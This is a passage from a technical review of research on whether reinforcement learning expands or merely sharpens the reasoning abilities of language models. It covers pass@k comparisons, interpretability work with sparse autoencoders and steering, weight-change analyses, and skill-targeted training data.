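| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

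Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had hardly changed. Further training added little to pass@1 and reduced coverage more than the first 150 steps had. The six algorithms tested performed similarly, and one of them, Reinforce++, ended about half a point above the base model at pass@256 on both sets of problems and on MATH-500. So RL does not always reduce the range of problems a model can solve, although none of the six clearly expanded it.

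Distillation, unlike RL, widened the range of problems a model could solve. A Qwen model trained by SFT on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved a much larger share of problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that a model can learn new reasoning patterns from a teacher, while current RL methods remain bounded by the base model's abilities.

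### Lucky guesses

With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, especially when the answer is a whole number, as on AIME. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each chain several times. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that other developers had trained using a variant of GRPO.

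The base model caught up with the RL model on ordinary pass@k, as usual, but the RL model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems are newer than the base model. The difference was less apparent on MATH-500 and another competition set, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

This objection weakens the case for sharpening but doesn't overturn it. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind each model's correct answers to the hardest problems it could solve. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The curves also crossed in coding, where a program can hardly pass every unit test by luck. Wen's judge required complete reasoning, so a base model that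 skipped steps could fail even when its method was sound.

Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning on average, provided that correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning. How strongly GRPO corrects a specific fault depends heavily on the size of that difference. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts reason correctly and 90% of those succeed, while 30% of flawed attempts succeed. The average advantage is then about +0.97 for correct reasoning and −0.24 for flawed reasoning. If 85% of flawed attempts succeed, the advantages shrink to +0.12 and −0.03. GRPO would therefore do very little to correct a faulty rule that usually gives the right answer, like the one in the aneurysm example. If the rule succeeded more often than valid reasoning, GRPO would reinforce it, a possibility that Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

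### Longer training and other tasks

"ProRL", short for "prolonged reinforcement learning", raised a different objection in 2025, that earlier experiments may have covered only one subject and stopped before the model could explore properly. The ProRL method trains a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for much longer on varied tasks. It keeps the drift penalty but periodically starts measuring drift from a more recent version of the model, so the penalty doesn't tie the model to its original starting point. The paper reported solutions that the starting model had not produced.

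Four of them later joined a more detailed test, which Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Invisible Leash*. The researchers compared ProRL with its starting model question by question, mostly with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts each. For the second version of ProRL, the results were:

| | ProRL solved it | ProRL did not |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model solved it | 2,388 | 175 |
| Starting model did not | 48 | 793 |

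After ProRL training, the model lost more than three times as many solvable questions as it gained. The starting model had solved about three times as many questions as it had missed, so the rates were similar, with about 7% of the previously solvable questions lost and about 6% of the others gained. Sampling the same model twice would also move some questions between the two groups by chance, but about equally in both directions, so chance is unlikely to explain the net loss.

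The effect differed greatly between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL was right 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. Training therefore made the model much more reliable on this task without increasing the number of questions it could solve. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other puzzle tasks, including a different graph-colouring task, ProRL still scored higher than the starting model at the largest number of attempts shown.

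Longer training alone doesn't seem to help. When the same team followed another RL run for 300 steps, pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either SFT or RL. On Minerva, RL scored higher with one attempt per problem (40.8% against 36.0%), but SFT scored higher with 256 (66.9% against 55.2%).

The range of tasks and the strength of the starting model may matter more. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes Guru, a pair of models trained with RL in several subjects. On AIME 2024, the pass@k curves of the 7-billion-parameter model and its base model crossed, but those of the 32-billion-parameter model and its base did not. On Zebra puzzles, logic problems that are probably rarer in pretraining data, RL expanded the range of problems both models could solve.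 Yue and colleagues found that the curves crossed on AIME 2024 for another RL model trained from Qwen2.5-32B, so size alone doesn't determine whether they cross.

### Which errors GRPO removes

Pass@k measures whether a right answer appears among k samples, but not how close it is to becoming the model's usual answer. *Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) splits a model's errors into four layers according to what would remove them. The split uses temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 1 the model samples from its own probabilities, and at 0.6 it favours likelier tokens more strongly.

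The table shows the percentage of attempts on MATH-500 that fail in each way, before and after 150 steps of GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

| Layer | What would remove the error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Noise from sampling | Lowering the temperature to 0.6 | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| 2. The right answer is the most common but not the only one | A majority vote over 16 answers | 16.5 | 11.1 |
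| 3. The right answer appears but loses the vote | Knowing which answer is right | 15.6 | 16.8 |
| 4. The right answer doesn't appear in 16 attempts | Help from outside the model | 16.4 | 16.4 |

Pass@1 at temperature 1 rose from 38.8% to 51.4%, and all of the net gain came from the first two layers. A lower temperature and a vote would have removed the errors in those layers without any training. The third layer rose by only about six questions in one run, which is weak evidence of harm. But GRPO didn't reduce this layer, where the checker's access to the right answer should help most.

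Fan explains this with an identity. Let $q(a)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$, and $a^*$ the correct answer. The Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probabilistic forecast is, can be written here as $2q(a^*) - \sum_a q(a)^2$, so that 1 is perfect. Then

$$\text{pass@1} = q(a^*) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Brier} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a q(a)^2$$

The second term is half the chance that two independent attempts agree. It grows when the model concentrates on one answer, whether or not that answer is right. If three answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the chance of agreement is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the term is 0.19.

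| | First answer correct | Second answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 1.00 − 0.38 = 0.62 | 0.60 − 0.38 = 0.22 |
| Half the Brier score | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Half the sum of squares | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Pass@1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The sharpening term is 0.19 in both cases because it doesn't depend on which answer is correct. During training, it gives each answer a reward equal to that answer's current probability. The average reward is 0.38, so relative to the average the first answer gets +0.12, the second −0.08 and the third −0.18. When the second answer is correct, the term pushes the model away from it and toward the first answer, which is wrong.

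On that problem alone, training still moves towards the right answer, because adding the part that depends on the correct answer gives the second answer +0.70 and the other two −0.30 each. The identity is only a rearrangement, so it doesn't by itself show that RL suppresses rare right answers. Such suppression requires the model to treat different problems alike.

Suppose a model can't tell two kinds of problem apart. The usual method gives the right answer, A, for 70% of them. The other 30% contain a subtle condition that makes the answer B. If the model answers A with probability $q$ and B otherwise, its expected pass@1 is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, which is highest when it always answers A. The Brier score is best when it answers A 70% of the time. At that rate, it would find B within 16 attempts on 99.7% of the exceptional problems, and RL would have successes to build on once the model learned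 to notice the condition. Many specific weaknesses have this form, in which a shortcut works for ordinary cases but fails for exceptions.

Fan proposes training on the Brier score first and restoring the sharpening term near the end. In a simulation, this raised pass@16 from 86.6% to 97.8%, but the method hasn't been tried on a language model. Even in theory, the method doesn't reach the fourth layer, which Fan says still requires distillation or an outside search.

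*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise predicts that RL does the most damage on problems the base model rarely solves, because training can settle on a wrong answer before the model has sampled a right one.

Some pass@1 gains come from the model learning to finish within the length limit. When Fan trained a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, GRPO added 1.0 to 5.5 points. Forcing both versions to answer when they reached the limit reduced the difference to between −0.9 and +1.5 points, so the model had mainly learned to finish in time. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) separates this effect from the ability to solve new problems by counting a problem as newly solved only if the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. By this test, RL rarely enables a model to solve new problems. The test even overcounts them, since a starting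 model that solves a problem 10% of the time would fail all eight attempts in 43% of cases.

### Rare moves in chess

In ordinary language models, researchers can't easily tell whether an ability came from pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training models on chess alone. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, used SFT to teach them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied GRPO to puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct.

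The study estimated the probability of each legal move from 128 written chains of reasoning per position to see where RL moved probability. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured. These effects partly cancelled out. RL raised pass@1 throughout, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in all but the smallest of the four model sizes in the main comparison.

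Shen and colleagues conclude that RL does more than sharpen. This is right if sharpening means making likely moves more likely, and a formula that strengthened all preferences uniformly fitted the changes only moderately well. But a move with a 4% chance already appears at least once in 16 attempts 48% of the time, so making it more likely is valuable but doesn't require a new ability. After RL, the models considered more alternatives and proposed better moves, but they hardly searched deeper and still struggled with continuations of more than five moves.

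Pretraining strongly affected what RL could achieve. Models that predicted human games better scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models that had seen more games improved faster. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained mostly on mathematical text. When the total computing budget was small, spending most of it on pretraining worked better, but the best share for RL rose as the budget grew.

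### New strategies from simpler steps

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, give the clearest evidence that RL can add new reasoning abilities. They pretrained a small model on an artificial language in which each letter can expand into certain strings, which can also contract back into the letter. For example, "ae" contracts to "c", and "bc" contracts to "a". They then used RL to train the model to reduce a long string to a single letter, rewarding it only for giving the right final letter in the right format.

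The model's answers could be at most 256 tokens long. On harder problems the ordinary solution didn't fit, so the model needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a" by combining the two rules above. The pretraining data contained only single steps, not these shortcuts. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, while the RL model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

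RL first made the single steps more reliable, and valid shortcuts overtook them only after about 12,500 training iterations. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful answers improved it faster than RL at first but then levelled off. That method copies every step of a successful answer, including invalid steps that did no harm. GRPO also learns from failed answers, which discourages steps that are more common in failed answers than in successful ones.

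The result also held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, in simplifying logic circuits. After SFT on single steps, it solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted the length limit but rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. In 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut that it had neither seen nor needed in training. It simplified "X or (Y xor Y)" to "X", which works because "Y xor Y" is always false.

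This is stronger evidence than a higher pass@k alone, because the researchers checked every step. But the length limit made the problems hard, so the model learned a shorter route through rules it already had. It also learned gradually. In the artificial language, 60% of the RL problems were short enough to solve one step at a time, so the model received rewards long before it had any shortcuts.

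Pretraining also mattered, because the model developed shortcuts reliably only if it had often seen several contractions in a row. Seeing as many contractions scattered among other steps did not have the same effect. Someone who wants RL to build a missing procedure may therefore first need to teach the model the procedure's parts in sequence, not just one by one.

### What each side now accepts

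The two sides now disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods. They found that sampling 32 answers per problem during training, instead of 8, slightly improved pass@k, and they leave open whether much larger training runs could surpass the base model. *The Invisible Leash* also reports that RL reaches new solutions on some tasks, although losses exceeded gains in every overall comparison in the paper.

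ProRL's developers, however, acknowledged from the start that some of its coverage had shrunk. Abdulsalam and colleagues think RL builds strategies from components already in the base model rather than inventing them from nothing. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reconciles the findings in a similar way, citing experiments in which RL extended what a model could do only when earlier training had provided the basic skills.

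*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers another explanation for the conflicting results. RL changes a model's internal representations very little, so it improves performance on easy problems much more than on hard ones. Training on hard problems can expand the range of problems a model can solve, but it also makes the model forget easier ones, and this forgetting can hide the gain on subjects the model has practised heavily. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, also found little internal change. They trained probes to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the activations of OLMo-2-1B, and the probes did about equally well at all 13 checkpoints of its RL training. However, they tested only one small model, and a model could learn to avoid mistakes without becoming better at representing them.

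Even fine-tuning the whole model may not add a basic skill that is missing altogether. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that when pretraining left basic retrieval and reasoning skills weak, full fine-tuning failed to add them unless it lasted about as long as pretraining. In the study's 8-billion-parameter models, the simplest kind of reasoning that joins two facts without writing out the steps began to appear only after a trillion tokens of pretraining.

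## Does reasoning have separable parts inside the network?

If RL mostly builds on components that a base model already has, it matters what those components are. Abdulsalam and colleagues could list theirs because they wrote the rules of their artificial language. Nobody has such a list for ordinary reasoning, though researchers have proposed several ways to divide it, mostly based on what models write. But repairing one part can leave the others unchanged only if the parts are also somewhat separate inside the network.

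### Four ways to divide reasoning

In the museum problem described earlier, children may enter only with an adult. Suppose a model writes, "Fifteen children would cost €60, but they have no adult with them, so they can't enter." The label for this step depends on how we divide reasoning into parts.

| Division | Some of its parts | Label for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Logical form | Modus ponens, modus tollens | Modus tollens: if children enter, an adult is with them; there is no adult; so they don't enter |
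| Operation | Calculation, enumeration, simulation | Enumeration, because the step rules out one case |
| Behaviour | Checking, backtracking, setting subgoals | Checking, because the step tests a candidate against the rules |
| Cognitive elements | 28, including selective attention and reasoning forward from known facts | Several at once |

Lei and colleagues use logical form. It is precise because logic settles whether an inference is valid, and a program can generate endless questions with the same form. But people often misapply a logical rule to abstract material and apply it correctly when the same task concerns a familiar social rule. This is a classic finding from psychology called the "content effect", which Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. If language models are similar, a model could make the aneurysm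 mistake in medicine and avoid it in law, and there would be no single faulty rule to repair.

Bai and colleagues divide reasoning into five skills by operation. It is fairly easy to write questions for each skill, but two tasks with the same label may not draw on the same ability. Their examples of enumeration include listing the primes in a range and writing a web page that lists the features of a rewards programme. A model could easily be good at writing the web page and bad at finding the primes.

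Reasoning can be divided by behaviour, meaning what the reasoner is doing at each point. Kargupta and colleagues cite four behaviours listed by Gandhi and colleagues: checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. These are easy to spot in a chain of thought, but a model can learn to write "let me check" without checking anything.

### The 28 cognitive elements

Kargupta and colleagues drew on decades of cognitive science to compile 28 elements of reasoning in four groups. Four elements are properties that sound reasoning should always have, such as logical coherence. Five concern managing one's own thinking, such as judging what one knows or choosing a strategy. Seven are ways to organise information, such as by cause, time or rank. The other 12 are operations, such as breaking up a problem or backtracking. Some elements are closely related. For example, "verification"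 means checking one step, while "evaluation" means judging whether the whole approach is working.

The first version of the paper, from November 2025, analysed 171,485 reasoning traces from 17 models. Of these, 18,000 were edited solutions from a dataset of image problems rather than a model's own reasoning. The researchers also recorded 54 traces from 18 people who solved problems aloud. GPT-4.1 marked the passages in the models' traces that showed each element.

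The researchers concluded that people nest their ideas hierarchically and monitor their own thinking, while models mostly reason forward in shallow steps. On loosely defined problems, models relied on a narrow range of strategies, although using a wider range worked better. The researchers also reviewed 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models. About 60% of these covered how models break up problems, but only 16% covered self-awareness and 8% covered evaluation.

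A later revision covers 192,212 traces from 18 models and has a much better human comparison, with 1,346 traces from people and 450 from 15 models on the same 30 problems. Some of the contrast between people and models disappeared. Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, and 25 of the 28 were more frequent there after adjusting for length. On a scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), hierarchical organisation averaged 0.90 in models and 0.34 in people, the opposite of what the first version suggested. However, people often leave practised steps unsaid when they think aloud, so the recordings may understate what they do.

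The difference in self-monitoring held up better. On loosely defined problems, people managed their goals and assessed their own abilities slightly more than on well-defined ones, while models did less of both and checked their work much less. Kargupta and colleagues think this fits the idea that models learn to check themselves through rewards for verifiable answers. This explanation is plausible, but the study includes no base models, so it can't separate the effect of those rewards from that of the rest of training.

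The table shows average scores for four elements on the 30 shared problems.

| Element | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Reasoning forward from known facts | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

When people got a problem wrong, their reasoning was usually much less coherent. The models' failed solutions were almost as coherent as their successful ones, so a reader would struggle to find the fault. A lack of verification was a better sign than incoherence that a model's solution was wrong.

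These correlations don't show which elements to train. Backtracking was more common in the models' correct solutions to these problems, but in the larger collection it was associated with failure on algorithmic problems. This may be because models backtrack after making a mistake.

Kargupta and colleagues also tried to use the elements to improve models. For each type of problem, they found the sequence of elements most associated with success, turned it into written instructions, and put these before the question. Successful solutions often began by picking out the relevant details, while models typically started deriving things at once. The first version of the paper reported gains of up to 60% on complex problems. In the revision, the average gain across 15 models was only 0.9 percentage points. The five strongest models gained 5.3 points and the five weakest lost 3.6.

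The strongest models gained most on dilemmas (18.8 points). But dilemmas have no checkable answer, so GPT-4.1 graded the responses against reference answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the instructions. Some of the gain may therefore come from answering more like Claude.

### What would make one division better than another

A division of reasoning into parts is good for diagnosis if different people assign the same labels and if failure on a few examples of one part predicts failure on the rest. Repair also requires generality and locality, which here test both the division and the repair method.

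If fine-tuning on medical examples removes the aneurysm mistake in medicine but not in law, either the method was too weak or the network produces the two mistakes through separate mechanisms. One experiment can't distinguish these explanations. If several quite different methods all fixed the mistake in medicine but not in law, separate mechanisms would be the more likely explanation.

Dividing reasoning into finer parts allows more precise repairs, but each part needs its own test questions. The 28 elements cover a great deal, but several often occur in one passage, so it would be hard to change one alone. They also distinguish poorly between models, since their ranking by frequency was almost identical across models from several families and training recipes, with a correlation of 0.92.

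People devised these four divisions without looking inside a network. Researchers can also start from a model's activations, group the sentences it represents similarly, and then ask what each group has in common.

### Finding behaviours in the activations

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2026) took this approach with nine pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a reasoning model trained from it. Four of the reasoning models were trained with RL (the Open-Reasoner-Zero series), four with SFT on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 (the R1-Distill series), and one, QwQ-32B, with SFT and then RL.

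At each layer, a language model represents a token in its context as a long list of numbers, $h$. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the list has 1,536 entries. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates this list by adding up a few directions from a fixed dictionary:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

The first step gives every direction in the dictionary a score and sets all but the $K$ largest scores to zero. The second step rebuilds the original list from the remaining scores. Training adjusts $W_e$, $W_d$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ to bring $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible. Because only $K$ directions can be used for any one input, each direction has to capture something that recurs across many inputs.

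Venhoff and colleagues averaged the activations over each sentence of the models' reasoning, assuming that a sentence serves one to three functions. They used very small dictionaries, with 5 to 50 directions, to capture broad kinds of reasoning step instead of details of wording. After finding the directions, they had a language model read sentences that activated each one and write a title and description for it.

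The resulting categories were fairly stable. When the researchers trained the autoencoder for one 7-billion-parameter model five times with different seeds, 93% of the directions had a close match in another run. Earlier work on large dictionaries had found matches for about 30%. People who labelled the same groups of sentences agreed with the automatic labels for 14 of 15 categories.

Other choices still shaped the result. The researchers settled on 5 to 15 categories per model because their quality scores levelled off as the dictionaries grew. To check that the categories were independent, they asked a language model how similar the categories' descriptions were, but two descriptions can differ a great deal even if the network can't change one behaviour without the other. The categories also lean towards mathematics.

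### Steering the base model

An autoencoder finds directions that vary with a behaviour, but these need not cause it. Venhoff and colleagues therefore trained a steering vector $v_c$ for each category $c$. Adding this vector to the base model's activations, about 37% of the way through its layers, should make the model show the behaviour:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_c$$

A small additional network sets the strength, $\alpha$. To train the vectors, the researchers ran the reasoning model's solutions through the base model and found the tokens where the two models would have continued differently. The autoencoder assigned each of these tokens to a category. Training then adjusted that category's vector to make the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token.

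Finally, they combined the two models into a hybrid. Both models predict each token, and if their predictions match, the hybrid uses that token. If not, the autoencoder picks a category from the reasoning model's activations, and the base model chooses the token with that category's vector added to its own activations. The reasoning model thus determines when the base model uses each behaviour as it writes the answer.

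The researchers measured how much of the improvement from training the hybrid recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

These are the results on MATH-500, in percent.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | RL | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95 |
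| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | RL | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | RL | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | SFT | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6 |
| R1-Distill 8B | SFT | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1 |
| R1-Distill 14B | SFT | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18 |
| R1-Distill 32B | SFT | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14 |

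Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered on average 76% of the gap for the RL models. The reported average for SFT is 11%, but it seems to include QwQ-32B, and the four models trained only with SFT average 8.5%. The comparison at 32 billion parameters is the most convincing because the models share a base model and reach similar scores. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while SFT on another model's solutions teaches new ones.

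In tests on two of the RL models, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, but choosing the category at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the learned vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model.

The "when" slogan fits the larger RL models less well. On the two harder tests, the 7B and 32B hybrids recovered 52% of the gap on average, which leaves about half the improvement unexplained. The small models, which improved less, raise the overall average.

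Knowing when to use a behaviour is also a large part of the skill here. The hybrid runs the fully trained model at every token, so building it requires doing that training first. Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering only 5–12% of tokens couldn't convey enough information to reveal the answers. But choosing among 15 categories at 40 tokens can convey up to 156 bits, and 10 bits are enough to identify a three-digit number. Sparse steering alone therefore doesn't rule out revealing the answers, although it is hard to see how the vectors would encode them, since they are the same for every problem.

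The figures for SFT may be low because it created new mechanisms, but Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may instead have failed to find the right vectors in the base model. Similar doubts apply to an abstract listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, which reports that a direction linked to backtracking did not make the base model backtrack. The abstract suggests that training on reasoning reuses old representations in new circuits.

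The way to fix a specific weakness depends on whether the problem is when the model uses a skill or how it uses it. If a model can check its work but rarely does, learning when to check may be enough. But checking the aneurysm inference more often won't help if the model applies the same faulty rule each time it checks.

### Where training changes the weights

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, unlike steering, which changes only its activations. If the network stored each skill in its own small set of weights, training on one skill might change only that set. Some of the evidence on RL seems to support this.

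Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after RL or preference training with methods such as DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged after over 8,000 steps of RL. After SFT, only 6–15% of weights were unchanged.

They then repeated the training in two cases, freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. Each run produced almost the same model as before, and it scored at least as well. On MATH-500, one of these models reached 72.2%, compared with 69.8% after training all the weights. Changing the other weights was apparently unnecessary for that training run, although the researchers needed a full run to identify which weights mattered.

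A small set of changed weights isn't necessarily a separate part of the network. The changed weights were spread almost evenly over all the layers, and the changes to each matrix had nearly full rank, unlike LoRA's low-rank updates. About 60% of the changed weights were the same in runs with different random seeds, compared with 37% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues found more overlap than chance even with different training data. If each skill had its own weights, different training data should have changed more distinct sets of weights.

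How the models store numbers may explain part of this pattern. In their 16-bit format, possible values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of less than half that distance disappears when the weight is rounded. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted differences of up to 0.00001 as no change. Possible values are closer together for smaller weights, so smaller updates survive rounding, and these weights may be counted as changed in run after run, whatever the data. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model would write anyway. They found that the drift penalty and limits on the size of updates had little effect.

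*Scalpel vs. Hammer* (Rajani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO and SFT more directly by training the same model on the same mathematics problems. GRPO produced small gains in mathematics and slight losses on tests of knowledge, while SFT produced larger gains and larger losses. Both methods changed the query and key weights most, which determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. SFT made bigger changes overall and altered more of the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers.

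Rajani and colleagues suspected that these changes to the middle layers had damaged the model's knowledge, so they tested this by freezing parts of the model during training. Scores improved on GPQA's hardest questions but fell on other benchmarks. The test was therefore inconclusive, and locating the weight changes did not give them a way to prevent the damage.

Bai and colleagues report something quite different for Qwen3-14B. They compare the base model with two SFT versions and one RL version.

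| | SFT, short solutions | SFT, long chains of thought | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights changed | 97.83% | 97.80% | 97.81% |
| Number of weights changed | 1.44 billion | 1.44 billion | 1.44 billion |
| Total size of the changes | 29,462 | 29,034 | 29,134 |
| Input embedding weights changed | 97.04% | 97.04% | 97.03% |

They conclude that SFT and RL have different effects because of their training objectives, since both change about the same number of weights by about the same amount. Part of the conflict with Mukherjee and colleagues could come from a different way of counting changed weights, since a comparison at higher precision, with no minimum size for a change, would find far more of them.

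But the table also has problems. In a model with about 14 billion parameters, 98% would be roughly 14 billion weights, not 1.44 billion. The figure may be off by a factor of ten.

The near-identical sizes are harder to explain. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was 50 times higher for SFT (0.00005) than for RL (0.000001). RL made about four times as many updates, but with Adam, the usual optimiser, SFT could still have moved each weight about 12 times as far.

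The last row is also odd. A model looks up a list of numbers, called an input embedding, for each token, and the training signal reaches only the embeddings of tokens that occur in the data. Qwen3's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens covering many languages, and 47,000 mathematics problems are unlikely to use nearly all of them. The comparison may have picked up some other difference, such as a different starting version or number format, that hid the effects of training. That is only a guess, but the table is weak evidence that RL and SFT change the weights equally.

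### How well the divisions match the network

Bai and colleagues also looked for their five skills inside smaller models. They trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen3-4B and its SFT and RL versions, then counted how many of the learned directions matched each skill. In the middle layer, both kinds of training increased the share of directions that matched fact retrieval and diagnostic checking. The shares for calculation and simulation stayed about the same, and few directions matched enumeration in any version.

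Enumeration may therefore be a convenient name for several different processes, or the labelling may have missed it. The researchers chose the skills first and then matched directions to them, so other divisions might fit just as well. Counting directions also doesn't show that the model uses them. Venhoff and colleagues provide better evidence for behaviours, because adding their vectors changed what the base model wrote and how often its answers were correct.

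The divisions seen in a model's behaviour seem to match its internal ones only partly. Researchers can find directions for broad behaviours and use them to steer a base model, at least in mathematics. The evidence for the five operations is weaker. None of these studies looked for individual logical forms or linked any part of reasoning to its own set of weights. The same weights could produce several directions, so a behaviour that researchers can steer separately might still be hard to retrain without changing others.

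Models that behave similarly can also rely on different mechanisms. The RL and SFT models that Venhoff and colleagues studied yielded behavioural categories of similar quality, but the base model's vectors reproduced much of the improvement only for the RL models. Two models could therefore need different fixes for the same weakness in their written reasoning.

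## Can training data be aimed at a model's weak skills?

If researchers can choose training examples that correct a fault, they may not need to know where in the network it lies. Lei and colleagues argue that broad training wastes effort on patterns a model already handles well. The most direct solution is to change the data and keep SFT or RL as it is.

The developer first tests the model and collects its failed answers. A person or another model labels each one with the skills the model lacked, and the label counts give a profile of its weaknesses. The developer then selects or writes problems to match that profile. Suppose that 40 out of 100 failed answers went wrong in solving an equation and 10 in handling a fraction. With five practice problems per label, the new training set has 200 problems on equations and 50 on fractions. After training the model on the new set, the developer tests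 it again, both on the targeted skills and on everything else. Researchers have been least thorough in testing everything else, which would show whether the training affected only the targeted skills.

### Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training

*Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure (STAT) to small models that ordinary SFT no longer improved. The students were Qwen2.5-3B and two instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini acted as the teacher, though it scores only about 13 points higher than Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, the set of competition problems that MATH-500 is drawn from.

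The method started with a list of 128 skills in seven subjects, which earlier researchers had compiled with a language model's help. The teacher labelled each MATH question with up to five of these skills. Each student then answered 1,000 validation questions, and a reward model scored every step of its answers. A question counted as difficult if the last step or the average scored 0.85 or less, or if any earlier step scored 0.7 or less. This test doesn't require knowing the right answers, and it can flag a correct answer that the student reached by bad reasoning.

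The teacher then read the student's answers to 500 difficult questions and named two or three missing skills for each. In one variant, STAT-Sel, the researchers drew five existing training questions for every missing skill. In the other, STAT-Syn, they showed a language model three existing questions that use the skill and asked for two new ones, each with three solutions. They kept a new question only if at least two solutions agreed. Each training set had about 4,000 different questions and 9,500 question-answer pairs.

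The skill a model lacks often differs from the question's apparent topic. In one example, the student model had to find a constant in the equation of an ellipse. It handled the geometry correctly but made a mistake solving the last equation. A method that looks for similar questions would give it more ellipse questions, while STAT-Syn gave it an equation to solve.

To test whether this difference matters, He and colleagues built two controls that picked or generated questions by their similarity to the difficult ones, measured by a text-embedding model. Other controls used the original training set, the same questions with solutions rewritten by the teacher, or only the hardest questions. The table gives some results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in percent. "Difficult MATH" contains test questions that the reward model flagged for this student, and the AIME figure is pass@64.

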